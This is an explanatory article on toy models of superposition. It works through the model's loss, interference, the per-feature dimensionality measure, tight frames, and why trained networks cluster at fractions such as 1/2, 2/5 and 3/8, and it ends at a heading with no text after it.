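# Fractional feature dimensionality and tegum products in toy models of superposition

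## The toy model: storing many sparse features in few dimensions

A toy model of superposition is a small neural network trained to compress a long list of numbers into a much shorter one and then reconstruct the original. Each number represents a feature, a property that an input may or may not have, and most of the numbers are zero for any given input. These networks can store more features than they have dimensions, so each feature effectively gets a fraction of a dimension. In trained networks, the fractions cluster at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, and each value corresponds to a particular geometric shape. Larger arrangements often split into several of these shapes at right angles to one another. Geometers call this kind of arrangement a tegum product.

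Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and Harvard University introduced the model in *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022. It interested interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute internally, because single neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated features. Storing many features in few dimensions would explain this, and also why it is hard to list all of a network's features to check it for harmful behaviour.

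### The data, the network and the loss

Each input is a vector x of n numbers, and each coordinate xᵢ is one feature. In the synthetic data, xᵢ is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. S is called the sparsity. At S = 0.9, a feature is active (nonzero) on one input in ten on average. Elhage and colleagues chose sparse data because features in the natural world tend to be rare. For example, most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. They describe their choice of a uniform distribution for the nonzero values as arbitrary.

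The network has a single weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. It compresses the input to m numbers, the hidden vector

h = Wx,

and then reconstructs the n features as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, so the network reads out each feature along the same direction it used to store it. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The bias b is a list of n adjustable constants, one per output. If the network does not store a feature at all, the bias lets it output that feature's average value, which is a better guess than zero.

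Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

the squared error of the reconstruction, added up over inputs and features. The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. It stands in for the fact that some features matter more than others to a real task, as floppy ears matter to a network that must tell breeds of dog apart.

### Feature vectors and interference

Column i of W is the feature vector Wᵢ, and the hidden vector is a weighted sum of these columns: h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ. When only one feature is active, h lies along that feature's vector, and its length grows with the feature's value.

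To read a feature back, the network takes the inner product of h with the feature's own vector. (The inner product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point apart, and zero when they are orthogonal, that is, at right angles.) Before the bias and the ReLU, output i is therefore

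Wᵢ·h = ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ.

The first term is the signal, which is reconstructed at full strength if the vector has length 1. The other terms are interference, the effect of other active features on this one's reconstruction. Interference is zero if the vectors are orthogonal, but an m-dimensional space contains at most m mutually orthogonal nonzero vectors. Superposition means storing more than m features, so some inner products must be nonzero. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also includes recovery in its definition, requiring that some decoder can recover every feature to within a stated tolerance.

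The inner products of the feature vectors form the n × n Gram matrix WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature vectors, and its other entries are the interference between features. Since x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), this matrix and the bias determine the network's output for every input. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the entries of WᵀW as the effective weights from each feature to every other. In a perfect network, WᵀW would be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is impossible because WᵀW has rank at most m, while the identity has rank n, which is larger than m.

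### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has n = 2 and m = 1, so W is a pair of numbers and h is a single number. The network could use W = [1, 0], which keeps the first feature and discards the second, or W = [0, 1], which does the reverse. It could also use W = [1, −1], which places the two features in opposite directions along a line. This arrangement is called a digon, or antipodal pair, and its Gram matrix has 1s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere.

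With W = [1, −1] and no bias, h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, with value 0.7, then h = 0.7. The first output is 0.7 and the ReLU changes the second from −0.7 to 0, so the reconstruction is exact. If only the second feature is active, with value 0.4, then h = −0.4 and the outputs are 0 and 0.4, which is also exact. In both cases, the sign of h identifies the active feature and the magnitude of h gives that feature's value.

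The scheme fails when both features are active. If their values are 0.7 and 0.4, the hidden number is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Both outputs are too low by 0.4, and in general each falls short by the smaller of the two values. If the values are equal, they cancel, and the network produces the same outputs as when neither feature is active.

Two independent features are both active with probability (1 − S)², which is one input in a hundred at S = 0.9. When they are, the squared error on each of the two outputs is the square of the smaller value, which averages 1/6, so the pair's expected loss is (1 − S)²/3. Discarding one feature instead gives a loss proportional to 1 − S, so storing the two as an opposite pair gives the lower loss once features are rare enough.

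Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, found the crossing point for this case, with equal importance and no bias, by integrating the loss in closed form. The opposite pair has the lower loss once S exceeds about 0.418. Its best weights have magnitudes slightly above 1, which approach 1 as S does. Below that crossing point, the best solution gives both features the same weight, 1/√2, so the network stores roughly their sum and divides it equally between them. Tom McGrath of DeepMind had described this "confused feature" solution in a comment published with the original paper. Elhage et al. replied that they had not realised it could occur without correlated features.

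### Why the ReLU makes the difference

Remove the ReLU and the network becomes linear: x′ = WᵀWx + b. In the case of equal importance, once the bias has taken care of the averages, its expected loss is

σ² [ Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² ],

where σ² is the variance of a single feature. The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second is the price of interference, and since it squares the inner products, a negative one costs as much as a positive one. Elhage and colleagues describe the linear model as a contest between these two terms, feature benefit and interference.

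Overlap cannot reduce the loss below what the network achieves by storing m features along orthogonal directions and dropping the others. The bracketed term is the squared distance between the Gram matrix and the identity. The identity has n eigenvalues equal to 1, while the Gram matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, so the squared distance is at least n − m and the loss is at least σ²(n − m). The orthogonal arrangement reaches this minimum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same lower bound for any linear readout, so giving the linear network separate output weights does not help either. Each extra hidden dimension therefore lowers the minimum loss by σ², a linear decline that *The Persian Rug* (2024) also notes for features of this kind.

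A linear network performs principal component analysis, which keeps the m directions along which the data vary most. When the features are independent and identically distributed, the data vary equally in every direction, so many solutions tie, including ones with partial, overlapping feature vectors such as W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. The squared lengths of the feature vectors add up to exactly m in all of these solutions, so the network can spread its storage across more than m features but cannot increase the total.

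With the ReLU, negative interference on an inactive feature adds no loss, because the ReLU outputs zero, which is the correct value. The table gives the expected loss for two features in one dimension, calculated from the definitions above with stored vectors of length 1. The bias is set to its best value in the first two loss columns and to zero in the last, which puts the ReLU pair at some disadvantage when features are dense.

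| Sparsity S | One feature kept, one dropped | Opposite pair, linear output | Opposite pair, ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0833 | 0.1667 | 0.3333 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.2083 | 0.0833 |
| 0.9 | 0.0308 | 0.0617 | 0.0033 |
| 0.99 | 0.0033 | 0.0066 | 0.00003 |

In a linear network, storing two features as an opposite pair gives twice the error of dropping one of them, at every level of sparsity. With a ReLU, the pair's error is about one ninth of the error from dropping a feature at S = 0.9, and about one hundredth at S = 0.99. Shi and colleagues show the same effect for features that are either on or off. The best linear readout of an opposite pair explains half of each feature's variance however rare the features are, while the share explained by the ReLU readout approaches all of it as the features become rarer.

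In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 5 hidden dimensions on 20 features of steadily declining importance. The linear network always kept the five most important features, and so did the ReLU network when every feature was active on every input. As the features became sparser, the ReLU network began to store extra ones in superposition, starting with the less important. It stored them first in opposite pairs and later in other arrangements.

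Sparsity alone does not produce overlap; the model must also have fewer dimensions than features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran a control with 20 features and 20 dimensions. After 1,500 training steps, some features seemed to overlap at sparsities of 0.95 and 0.99, including 82 per cent of features at 0.99. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training examples, so the network takes longer to learn them, and until it does, it can look like a network in superposition.

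### The uniform case

From here on, we consider the uniform case, in which all features are independent, equally important and equally sparse. Every Iᵢ is then 1, so only n, m and S can vary. Elhage and colleagues studied this case mainly with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, and reported that the exact numbers matter little so long as n is much larger than m. Doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubled the number of features learned.

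Real features are almost certainly not uniform. Some are more common than others, and many occur together, which changes the directions of their vectors. In the toy model, features that are always active together tend to take orthogonal directions, while features that are never active together tend to take opposite ones. The uniform case removes these differences and correlations, so any structure in the trained weights must come from the network and the sparsity rather than from structure in the data.

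Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the equal-importance model with 10,000 features, of which about 50 were active on a typical input. In narrow networks, the features split into one group with vectors of substantial length and another with vectors of nearly zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The networks still stored more features than they had dimensions at every width tried.

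### Weights as polytopes

The n columns of W are n points in a space of m dimensions, and one can take those points as the corners of a polytope, the general term for flat-sided shapes such as polygons and polyhedra in any number of dimensions. Features with zero vectors sit at the origin and drop out of the picture. Rotating the whole arrangement changes every entry of W but none of the inner products, so the Gram matrix, and with it the network's output, stays the same. What matters is the shape and not which way it faces. (Rotation also makes each hidden unit respond to a different mixture of features, even where the feature vectors are all orthogonal. A unit that responds to several features is therefore not, by itself, proof of superposition.)

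The opposite pair is the simplest such shape, with two corners on a line and the origin halfway between them. Three equal features in two dimensions can form an equilateral triangle, with vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only one feature is active, with value t, the outputs before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative outputs to zero, so the model recovers the active feature perfectly.

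A regular pentagon fits five features into two dimensions, but with more interference. Each vector has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with an inner product of about 0.31, and two vectors further away at 144 degrees, with an inner product of about −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative interference but not the positive. Trained networks therefore learn a slightly negative bias, which cuts off small positive signals, and somewhat longer vectors, which offset the bias's effect on the active feature.

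Each shape also has inputs that W maps to zero. W = [1, 0] loses the direction (0, 1), the second feature on its own, which is common in sparse data. The opposite pair loses (1, 1), and the triangle loses (1, 1, 1), where all three features are active at equal strength. At S = 0.9, all three are active together on one input in a thousand.

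## How feature dimensionality is calculated

One way to measure how much room a network gives its features is to take an average. If every stored feature vector has a length of about 1, the squared lengths of all the vectors add up to roughly the number of stored features, and m divided by this sum is the number of hidden dimensions per feature. Elhage and colleagues began with this average, but it cannot show whether some features get a larger share than others. They therefore defined a separate quantity for each feature, its feature dimensionality:

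Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is the unit vector along Wᵢ, that is, Wᵢ divided by its own length. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity.

The numerator is the squared length of the feature's vector, Wᵢ, and measures how strongly the network stores the feature. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of every feature vector onto the direction of Wᵢ, and measures how many features share that direction. A unit vector along that direction adds 1 to the sum, a unit vector at 60 degrees to it adds 1/4, and any vector at right angles to it adds 0.

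The sum includes feature i itself, whose own term is ‖Wᵢ‖². Writing this term separately gives

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / (‖Wᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²).

The remaining sum contains only squares, so it cannot be negative, and Dᵢ lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 only if every other feature vector is orthogonal to Wᵢ, in which case the feature has a dimension to itself. If a feature's vector is zero, the formula gives 0/0. Scherlis and colleagues set the value to 0 in this case because, when other vectors overlap with a vector that shrinks towards zero, its dimensionality also shrinks towards zero.

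Rotating the hidden space doesn't change the inner products, so every Dᵢ stays the same. Multiplying W by a constant c also leaves Dᵢ unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both multiplied by c². The slightly longer vectors that networks learn for a pentagon therefore don't affect Dᵢ, provided that all five are longer by the same factor. Changing the length of only one vector does affect the dimensionalities. In a digon whose vectors have lengths 1 and 1/2, the longer one has D = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5 and the shorter one has D = (1/4)/(1/4 + 1) = 1/5.

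Dᵢ also has a statistical meaning. Take output i before the bias and the ReLU. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the share of this output's variance that comes from feature i is

‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

which is Dᵢ with the numerator and the denominator both multiplied by ‖Wᵢ‖². Scherlis and colleagues prove that this is the squared correlation between the feature and its output. In a digon it is 1/2, the same share that Shi and colleagues found for a linear readout. The full network does much better than that on sparse data, so a dimensionality of 1/2 describes how two features share a direction and should not be read as a score for the quality of the reconstruction.

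### Values for the simple shapes

The last formula uses only row i of the Gram matrix. Dᵢ is the square of the diagonal entry in that row divided by the sum of the squares of all the entries in the row. If the vectors have length 1, the diagonal entry is 1, so Dᵢ is 1 divided by that sum.

For a digon, the row is (1, −1), the squares add up to 2, and D = 1/2. For an equilateral triangle, the row is (1, −1/2, −1/2), the squares add up to 3/2, and D = 2/3.

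By symmetry, a tetrahedron's four unit vectors add up to zero, and any two have the same inner product c. The inner product of one vector with the sum of all four is 1 + 3c, which must be zero, so c = −1/3. The squared inner products then add up to 1 + 3/9 = 4/3, so D = 3/4.

In a pentagon of unit vectors, each vector has an inner product of about 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and about −0.809 with each of the two vectors further away. The squares of these two values are about 0.095 and 0.655, and their exact sum is 3/4. Including the vector's inner product with itself, which is 1, the squared inner products add up to 1 + 2 × 3/4 = 5/2, so D = 2/5.

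| Arrangement | Vectors | Dimensions spanned | Inner products with the other vectors | Sum of squares in the row | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Digon | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, twice | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, three times | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.309 and −0.809, twice each | 5/2 | 2/5 |

### Tight frames and the d/p rule

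In each row of the table, D is the number of dimensions divided by the number of vectors, or d/p for p vectors in d dimensions. This requires the vectors to cover their space evenly, so it does not hold for every arrangement of equal features. The mathematics for this comes from frame theory, which studies sets of vectors that may have more members than they need to span a space.

The central object is the frame operator WWᵀ, an m × m matrix. (The Gram matrix WᵀW is the same product in the opposite order.) For any unit vector u,

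uᵀWWᵀu = Σⱼ (u·Wⱼ)²,

which measures how strongly the feature vectors together cover the direction u. If we choose u = Ŵᵢ, this is the denominator of Dᵢ. Dimensionality is therefore a feature's squared length divided by the total coverage of its direction, a form that Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use throughout their analysis of the toy model.

A set of vectors is a tight frame if the coverage is the same in every direction of the space it spans. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, write the condition as WWᵀ = A·I, where I is the identity matrix and A is a positive number. They illustrate it with a triangle whose three vectors stand for red, green and blue:

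(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2).

The squares of the horizontal coordinates add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, and those of the vertical coordinates add up to 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2. The products of each vector's two coordinates add up to zero. The frame operator is therefore 3/2 times the identity, so A = 3/2.

The general rule takes two steps. Suppose that p vectors of length 1 form a tight frame in d dimensions.

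1. Find A by comparing traces (the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries). WWᵀ and WᵀW always have the same trace. The trace of WᵀW is p, because each of its p diagonal entries is 1. The trace of A·I in d dimensions is Ad. Hence A = p/d. Mixon, Needham and colleagues (2021), in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem*, give this argument.
2. Find the denominator of Dᵢ. It is the coverage of the direction Ŵᵢ, which is A in a tight frame, as it is for every other direction. The numerator is 1, so Dᵢ = 1/A = d/p.

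If all the vectors have some other common length, the scale cancels and the result is still d/p. If their lengths differ, the denominator is still A, so Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖²/A, which is proportional to the vector's squared length. For example, the digon with lengths 1 and 1/2 has A = 5/4.

The rule also applies to a group of vectors inside a larger network if every vector outside the group is orthogonal to it, because the outside vectors then add nothing to the denominator. Here d is the number of dimensions the group spans. For example, each feature in such a triangle still has a dimensionality of 2/3 in a network with 30 hidden dimensions.

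Apart from the dedicated dimension, every shape in the table is a simplex or a regular polygon. A simplex has d + 1 corners in d dimensions. *Real eigenstructure of regular simplex tensors* (2022) describes how to construct one by projecting d + 1 mutually orthogonal unit vectors onto the space orthogonal to (1, 1, …, 1) and rescaling them to length 1. The resulting vectors form a tight frame with A = (d + 1)/d, so D = d/(d + 1). This gives 1/2 for the digon, 2/3 for the triangle, 3/4 for the tetrahedron, and 4/5 for the simplex in four dimensions. A regular polygon with k corners spans two dimensions, so D = 2/k, which gives 2/5 for the pentagon, 1/3 for the hexagon, and 1/4 for the octagon.

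Regular shapes are tight because of their symmetry. If a shape covered some directions more than others, the most strongly covered directions would form a smaller subspace, such as a line within a plane, and every symmetry of the shape would map that subspace to itself. But a regular polygon has rotations that move every line through its centre, and the symmetries of a tetrahedron or a cube together leave no line or plane in place, so these shapes must cover all directions equally. *Topics on mathematical crystallography* (2014) states the general theorem that a set of vectors is a tight frame if its symmetries can carry any member to any other and preserve no smaller subspace.

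### The square antiprism

Elhage and colleagues matched the value 3/8 to the square antiprism, a solid whose eight corners form two parallel squares, one turned by 45 degrees relative to the other. This shape is also the eight-charge solution to the Thomson problem of arranging equal electric charges on a sphere to minimise their energy. The d/p rule would give 3/8 for eight vectors in three dimensions, but the antiprism's symmetry does not guarantee the equal coverage that the rule requires. Every symmetry of the antiprism maps the axis through the centres of its two squares to itself, so that axis can get more or less coverage than the directions across it, depending on how far apart the squares are.

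Put the eight corners on the unit sphere, with four at height h and four at height −h. Each corner then lies at a distance r from the axis, where r² = 1 − h². The coverage along the axis is the sum of the squared heights, 8h². The coverage in any horizontal direction is 4r², because each square contributes 2r² whichever way it faces. The vector to a corner has a horizontal part of length r and a vertical part of length h, so the total coverage in its direction is

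r² × 4r² + h² × 8h² = 4(1 − h²)² + 8h⁴.

Since the vector has length 1,

D = 1 / (4(1 − h²)² + 8h⁴).

The formula gives the expected values in two extreme cases. At h = 0, the antiprism is flat, its corners form a regular octagon, and the formula gives 1/4. At h = 1, each square has shrunk to a point, leaving eight vectors along a single line, and the formula gives 1/8.

To find the largest value, rewrite the denominator as

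8/3 + 12(h² − 1/3)².

The squared term is zero only at h² = 1/3, so D reaches its maximum of 3/8 at that height. This is also the height at which 8h² equals 4r² and the antiprism is a tight frame. Mixon and colleagues prove an inequality due to Welch, that the squared entries of the Gram matrix of p unit vectors in d dimensions sum to at least p²/d, with equality only for a tight frame. For eight vectors in three dimensions, the minimum is 64/3, or an average of 8/3 per row, so if all eight have the same dimensionality, their shared dimensionality cannot exceed 3/8.

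The square antiprism in most geometry books has edges of equal length and is slightly too squat to be tight. Each edge of a square has squared length 2r², and each edge between the squares has squared length (2 − √2)r² + 4h². Setting these equal gives h² ≈ 0.261 and D ≈ 0.366. Ivanov and colleagues list the square antiprism with the tight frames, at 3/8, but that value is exact only for the taller version with h² = 1/3. The difference between 0.366 and 0.375 is easy to miss on a plot, so a cluster of features near 3/8 does not establish the antiprism's height.

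### Different shapes with the same value

The corners of a cube on the unit sphere also lie at heights ±1/√3, so rotating the cube's top face by 45 degrees produces the antiprism with D = 3/8. This rotation does not change the frame operator, because a square covers all horizontal directions equally at any angle. The cube, the tight antiprism and every twisted shape between them therefore have D = 3/8. Ivanov and colleagues also note that counting vectors and dimensions does not distinguish the cube from the antiprism.

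The inner products do separate them. These are the values for one corner and the other seven:

| Shape | Inner products | Sum of squares, with the corner's own 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1/3 three times, −1/3 three times, −1 once | 8/3 |
| Square antiprism with h² = 1/3 | 1/3 twice, 0.138 twice, −1/3 once, −0.805 twice | 8/3 |

Two arrangements with identical dimensionalities can have different losses. For example, suppose only one feature is active, with value t, and the bias is zero. Positive interference then causes a squared error of about 0.33t² in the cube and 0.26t² in the antiprism.

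The value 1/2 is just as ambiguous. Four unit vectors in the plane at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees each have D = 1/2, but no two are opposite, so the arrangement contains no digon. Each vector is orthogonal to one of the others and has inner products of size 1/√2 with the remaining two, so its squared inner products, including the one with itself, add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. Two digons at right angles would also put four vectors in the plane at D = 1/2, but they would reconstruct any single active feature perfectly, while the first arrangement would make a squared error of between t²/2 and t², depending on which feature was active.

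The formula also ignores the signs of the inner products, because it squares them, so reversing any feature vector leaves all the dimensionalities unchanged. In the "confused feature" solution that McGrath reported, two features share the weight 1/√2. Each has D = 1/2, as in a digon, but their interference is positive, so the ReLU cannot remove it. Similarly, reversing one vector of a triangle gives three vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, each still with D = 2/3. These vectors still form a tight frame, but they are not a simplex because they don't add up to zero. Ivanov and colleagues include this zero-sum condition in their formal statement, but omit it when they say that d + 1 features forming a tight frame in d dimensions must be a simplex.

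Features that form a regular polygon can also have a dimensionality different from that polygon's usual value, because the denominator includes every feature in the network. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions. When the training set was large, five features formed a pentagon and the network barely represented the other 9,995. The dimensionality of the five was noticeably below the usual 2/5, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to the many tiny contributions from the rest. For example, if the pentagon's vectors had length 1 and the other 9,995 vectors had length 0.01 and pointed evenly in all directions, the small vectors would raise the denominator from 2.5 to about 3. The pentagon's features would then have D ≈ 1/3, the usual value for a hexagon.

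Scherlis and colleagues point out that a full set of dimensionalities does not determine W. The frame operator does not determine the shape either, since it is the same for the cube and the tight antiprism. The Gram matrix does determine the shape, because two frames have equal Gram matrices exactly when a rotation or reflection turns one into the other (*Regular two distance sets*, 2019). The order of the features is arbitrary, so a comparison between a trained network and a known shape has to allow for reordering the Gram matrix's rows and columns together.

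Three properties of the Gram matrix identify a shape. The diagonal gives the vectors' squared lengths, which D alone does not show, since even a very short vector has D = 1 if all the others are orthogonal to it. Dividing each off-diagonal entry by the lengths of its two vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, including its sign. The zeros show which features do not interfere with each other. A feature belongs to an isolated digon if its row has one cosine of −1 and zeros everywhere else off the diagonal.

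## Which fractions appear in trained models

The d/p rule allows far more values than trained networks produce. Vectors of equal length can form a tight frame for any p ≥ d, so geometry alone would permit 3/5, 4/7 or 5/6 as well as 1/2. To find out which values occur, Elhage and colleagues trained a series of uniform models with n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions. Every feature had importance 1, and all features in a network had the same sparsity S, which varied between networks.

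### The average number of dimensions per feature

They started with the average number of hidden dimensions per feature:

D* = m / ‖W‖²_F.

Here ‖W‖²_F is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared lengths of the feature vectors. If the model stores thirty features with vectors of length 1, D* = 1, and if it stores sixty, D* = 1/2.

Elhage and colleagues plotted D* against 1/(1 − S), which is 1 when every feature is active on every input and 100 at S = 0.99, so dense data are on the left and sparse data on the right. D* falls from left to right because sparser features interfere less often and the network can store more of them. However, the curve is flat at 1 for dense data and flattens again at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. They call these two values "sticky" and see a very loose resemblance to the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which the electrical conductance of a thin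 layer of electrons stays at certain fractional values while the magnetic field changes.

The weights on the lower plateau form digons. Thirty digons, one per hidden dimension, store 60 features and leave out the other 340.

A rough calculation suggests that the first plateau should end near 1/(1 − S) = 1.75. With two features and one hidden dimension, keeping one feature and dropping the other gives a loss of (1 − S)/3 − (1 − S)²/4, the variance of the dropped feature. A digon of unit vectors with no bias gives a loss of (1 − S)²/3. The two losses are equal when 1 − S = 4/7, and the digon's is lower for any sparser data. Trained networks can also adjust their biases and vector lengths, or settle into other shapes, so the plateau may end at a different sparsity.

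D* alone does not determine which shapes are in a network. For example, five tetrahedra and five square antiprisms would fill 30 dimensions with 20 + 40 = 60 features, giving D* = 1/2 with no digons.

### The lines in the scatter plot

Elhage and colleagues therefore calculated Dᵢ for each feature in each network and plotted the results as dots over the D* curve. The dots clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 0, and the researchers drew a line at each of these values.

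"Toy Models of Superposition" draws several of the networks as graphs to show the shapes behind the lines. Each node is a feature, and an edge joins any two features whose vectors are not orthogonal. The edge's weight is the absolute value of their inner product. A digon appears as two joined nodes, and a tetrahedron as four nodes all joined to one another. A cube and a square antiprism both appear as eight nodes all joined to one another, but only the cube has edges of weight 1, because its corners come in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions.

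The table gives the shape for each line above 0 and the contents of a network that fills all 30 dimensions with copies of that shape.

| Line | Shape | Copies in 30 dimensions | Features stored | Features left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 10 | 40 | 360 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 15 | 45 | 355 |
| 1/2 | Digon | 30 | 60 | 340 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 15 | 75 | 325 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism | 10 | 80 | 320 |

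Real networks often contain a mixture of shapes, but in at least one trained network all the stored features were in digons.

Elhage and colleagues plot the sparsity at which each cluster appears but do not list the values, though the D* curve indicates the order. If all the stored vectors have length 1 and the network uses its dimensions fully, D* is the mean dimensionality of the stored features. A network made up mostly of tetrahedra and triangles therefore has D* above 1/2 and lies to the left of the digon plateau, while one made up mostly of pentagons and antiprisms lies to the right, where the data are sparser.

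In the same paper, a smaller network with five features of declining importance in two dimensions formed two digons at S = 0.8 (1/(1 − S) = 5) and dropped the least important feature. At S = 0.9 (1/(1 − S) = 10), it stored all five as a pentagon. Five equally important features also formed a regular pentagon at S = 0.95. These networks had only five features to store, so the same changes may come at somewhat different sparsities in the 400-feature model.

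The line at 0 represents the features that the network does not store. Most features are on this line, as the table shows, even in a network made entirely of antiprisms. All 400 features have the same statistics in the data, so which ones a network drops must depend on its random starting weights and training examples. Guo and colleagues found the same split between stored and dropped features on a larger scale, with 10,000 features. They also worked out that the number of hidden dimensions needed to store every feature grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of features active at once.

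This limits Elhage and colleagues' claim that the number of features does not matter as long as it is much larger than the number of hidden dimensions. The claim can hold only while the network leaves some features out. If the data are sparse enough for the network to store all 400 features, none will lie on the line at 0, and their average dimensionality can be at most 30/400 = 0.075, far below that of the lowest reported shape. Adding more features to the data will then change how many the network stores.

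### Why there is no line at 1

The D* curve has a plateau at 1, but the scatter plot has no line there. Elhage and colleagues say this is because individual features are indistinguishable from other directions in dense data.

At S = 0, the network behaves like the linear model, which has many equally good solutions when all the features are alike. Keeping 30 mixtures of features works as well as keeping 30 individual features. There are far more ways to choose mixtures, so a network that starts from random weights almost always ends up with them.

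In all of these solutions, the frame operator WWᵀ is the identity matrix. The coverage of every direction is then 1, and Dᵢ is simply ‖Wᵢ‖². The squared lengths add up to 30, which gives D* = 1, but they are spread over 400 features and average only 0.075. The individual dots therefore lie near the bottom of the plot while the average curve is at the top. D* counts stored features only when the vectors have lengths near 1 or 0, and most vectors in a dense network have neither. (The ReLU makes practically no difference here. Each output is 1/2 plus a fluctuation with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so it almost never reaches zero.)

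Differences in importance would break the tie, as in the 20-feature experiment, where the five most important features each had D = 1 on dense data.

### The missing 3/5

Fourteen fractions with denominators of 8 or less lie between 3/8 and 1, counting 3/8 but not 1. Almost any cluster in that range would therefore be close to one of them, so a match is weak evidence by itself. The absence of clusters at most of these fractions is more informative.

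The solution to the Thomson problem for five charges on a sphere is a triangular bipyramid, with three charges around the equator and one at each pole. Elhage and colleagues found features with the corresponding dimensionalities in the same networks, D = 2/3 for the equatorial corners and D = 1/2 for the poles. These values differ because the bipyramid consists of a triangle and a digon in orthogonal subspaces. If the network treated all five features equally, each would have D = 3/5. The dimensionalities sum to 3 either way, since 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3 and 5 × 3/5 = 3.

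An equal arrangement does exist, in which five unit vectors point outwards around a central axis, like the ribs of an umbrella, and their tips form a regular pentagon at height 1/√3. They form a tight frame, and each has D = 3/5. But each vector has an inner product of about 0.54 with both of its neighbours. If a single feature is active with value t and there is no bias, this positive interference causes a squared error of about 0.58t². The triangle and digon have no positive inner products, so they reproduce any single active feature exactly.

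Elhage and colleagues give the pentagonal bipyramid as a similar example. Its seven corners would each have D = 3/7 if they shared three dimensions equally, but the pentagon's five features have 2/5 and the digon's two have 1/2. This comparison doesn't work for an octahedron, because its six corners would each have 3/6 = 1/2 if they shared three dimensions equally, and each corner also has 1/2 if the octahedron is split into its three digons.

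### The missing 4/5 and 1/3

A regular four-dimensional simplex, which has five corners, would give 4/5, and a regular hexagon would give 1/3, but neither value is among the reported lines.

Interference explains the absence of hexagons fairly well. With unit vectors and no bias, a single active feature of value t causes a squared error of t²/2 in a hexagon, compared with about 0.19t² in a pentagon and 0.26t² in the square antiprism with D = 3/8. A network made entirely of hexagons would also have to store 90 features, so hexagons should appear only with very sparse data, if at all.

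Networks can form hexagons when they have fewer options. In another experiment by Elhage and colleagues, the model had two hidden dimensions and six features, grouped into pairs whose members were always active together. When the data were sparse, the six vectors formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. The 400-feature model has more options because it can leave features out or arrange them in three dimensions.

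The absence of 4/5 is harder to explain. Like the triangle and tetrahedron, the four-dimensional simplex has only negative inner products, so it reproduces a single active feature exactly. The plot probably has enough resolution to show 4/5, since it separates 2/5 from 3/8, which are half as far apart as 4/5 and 3/4. The number of hidden dimensions is also an unlikely reason, since seven of these simplices would fill 28 of the 30 dimensions, and a triangle or two digons could fill the other two.

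Elhage and colleagues suggest that arrangements in many dimensions are often built from pieces with one, two or three dimensions. A four-dimensional simplex would be larger than any of these pieces, but the suggestion does not explain why they stop at three dimensions. Alternatively, the simplex may have the lowest loss only over a narrow range of sparsities. That range would lie between the plateaus at 1 and 1/2, where the tetrahedron and the triangle also belong, and a finer sweep there could test this. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 networks, but they classify only the five shapes already reported in 2022, so their work does not show whether 4/5 or 1/3 ever occurs.

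### How robust the clusters are

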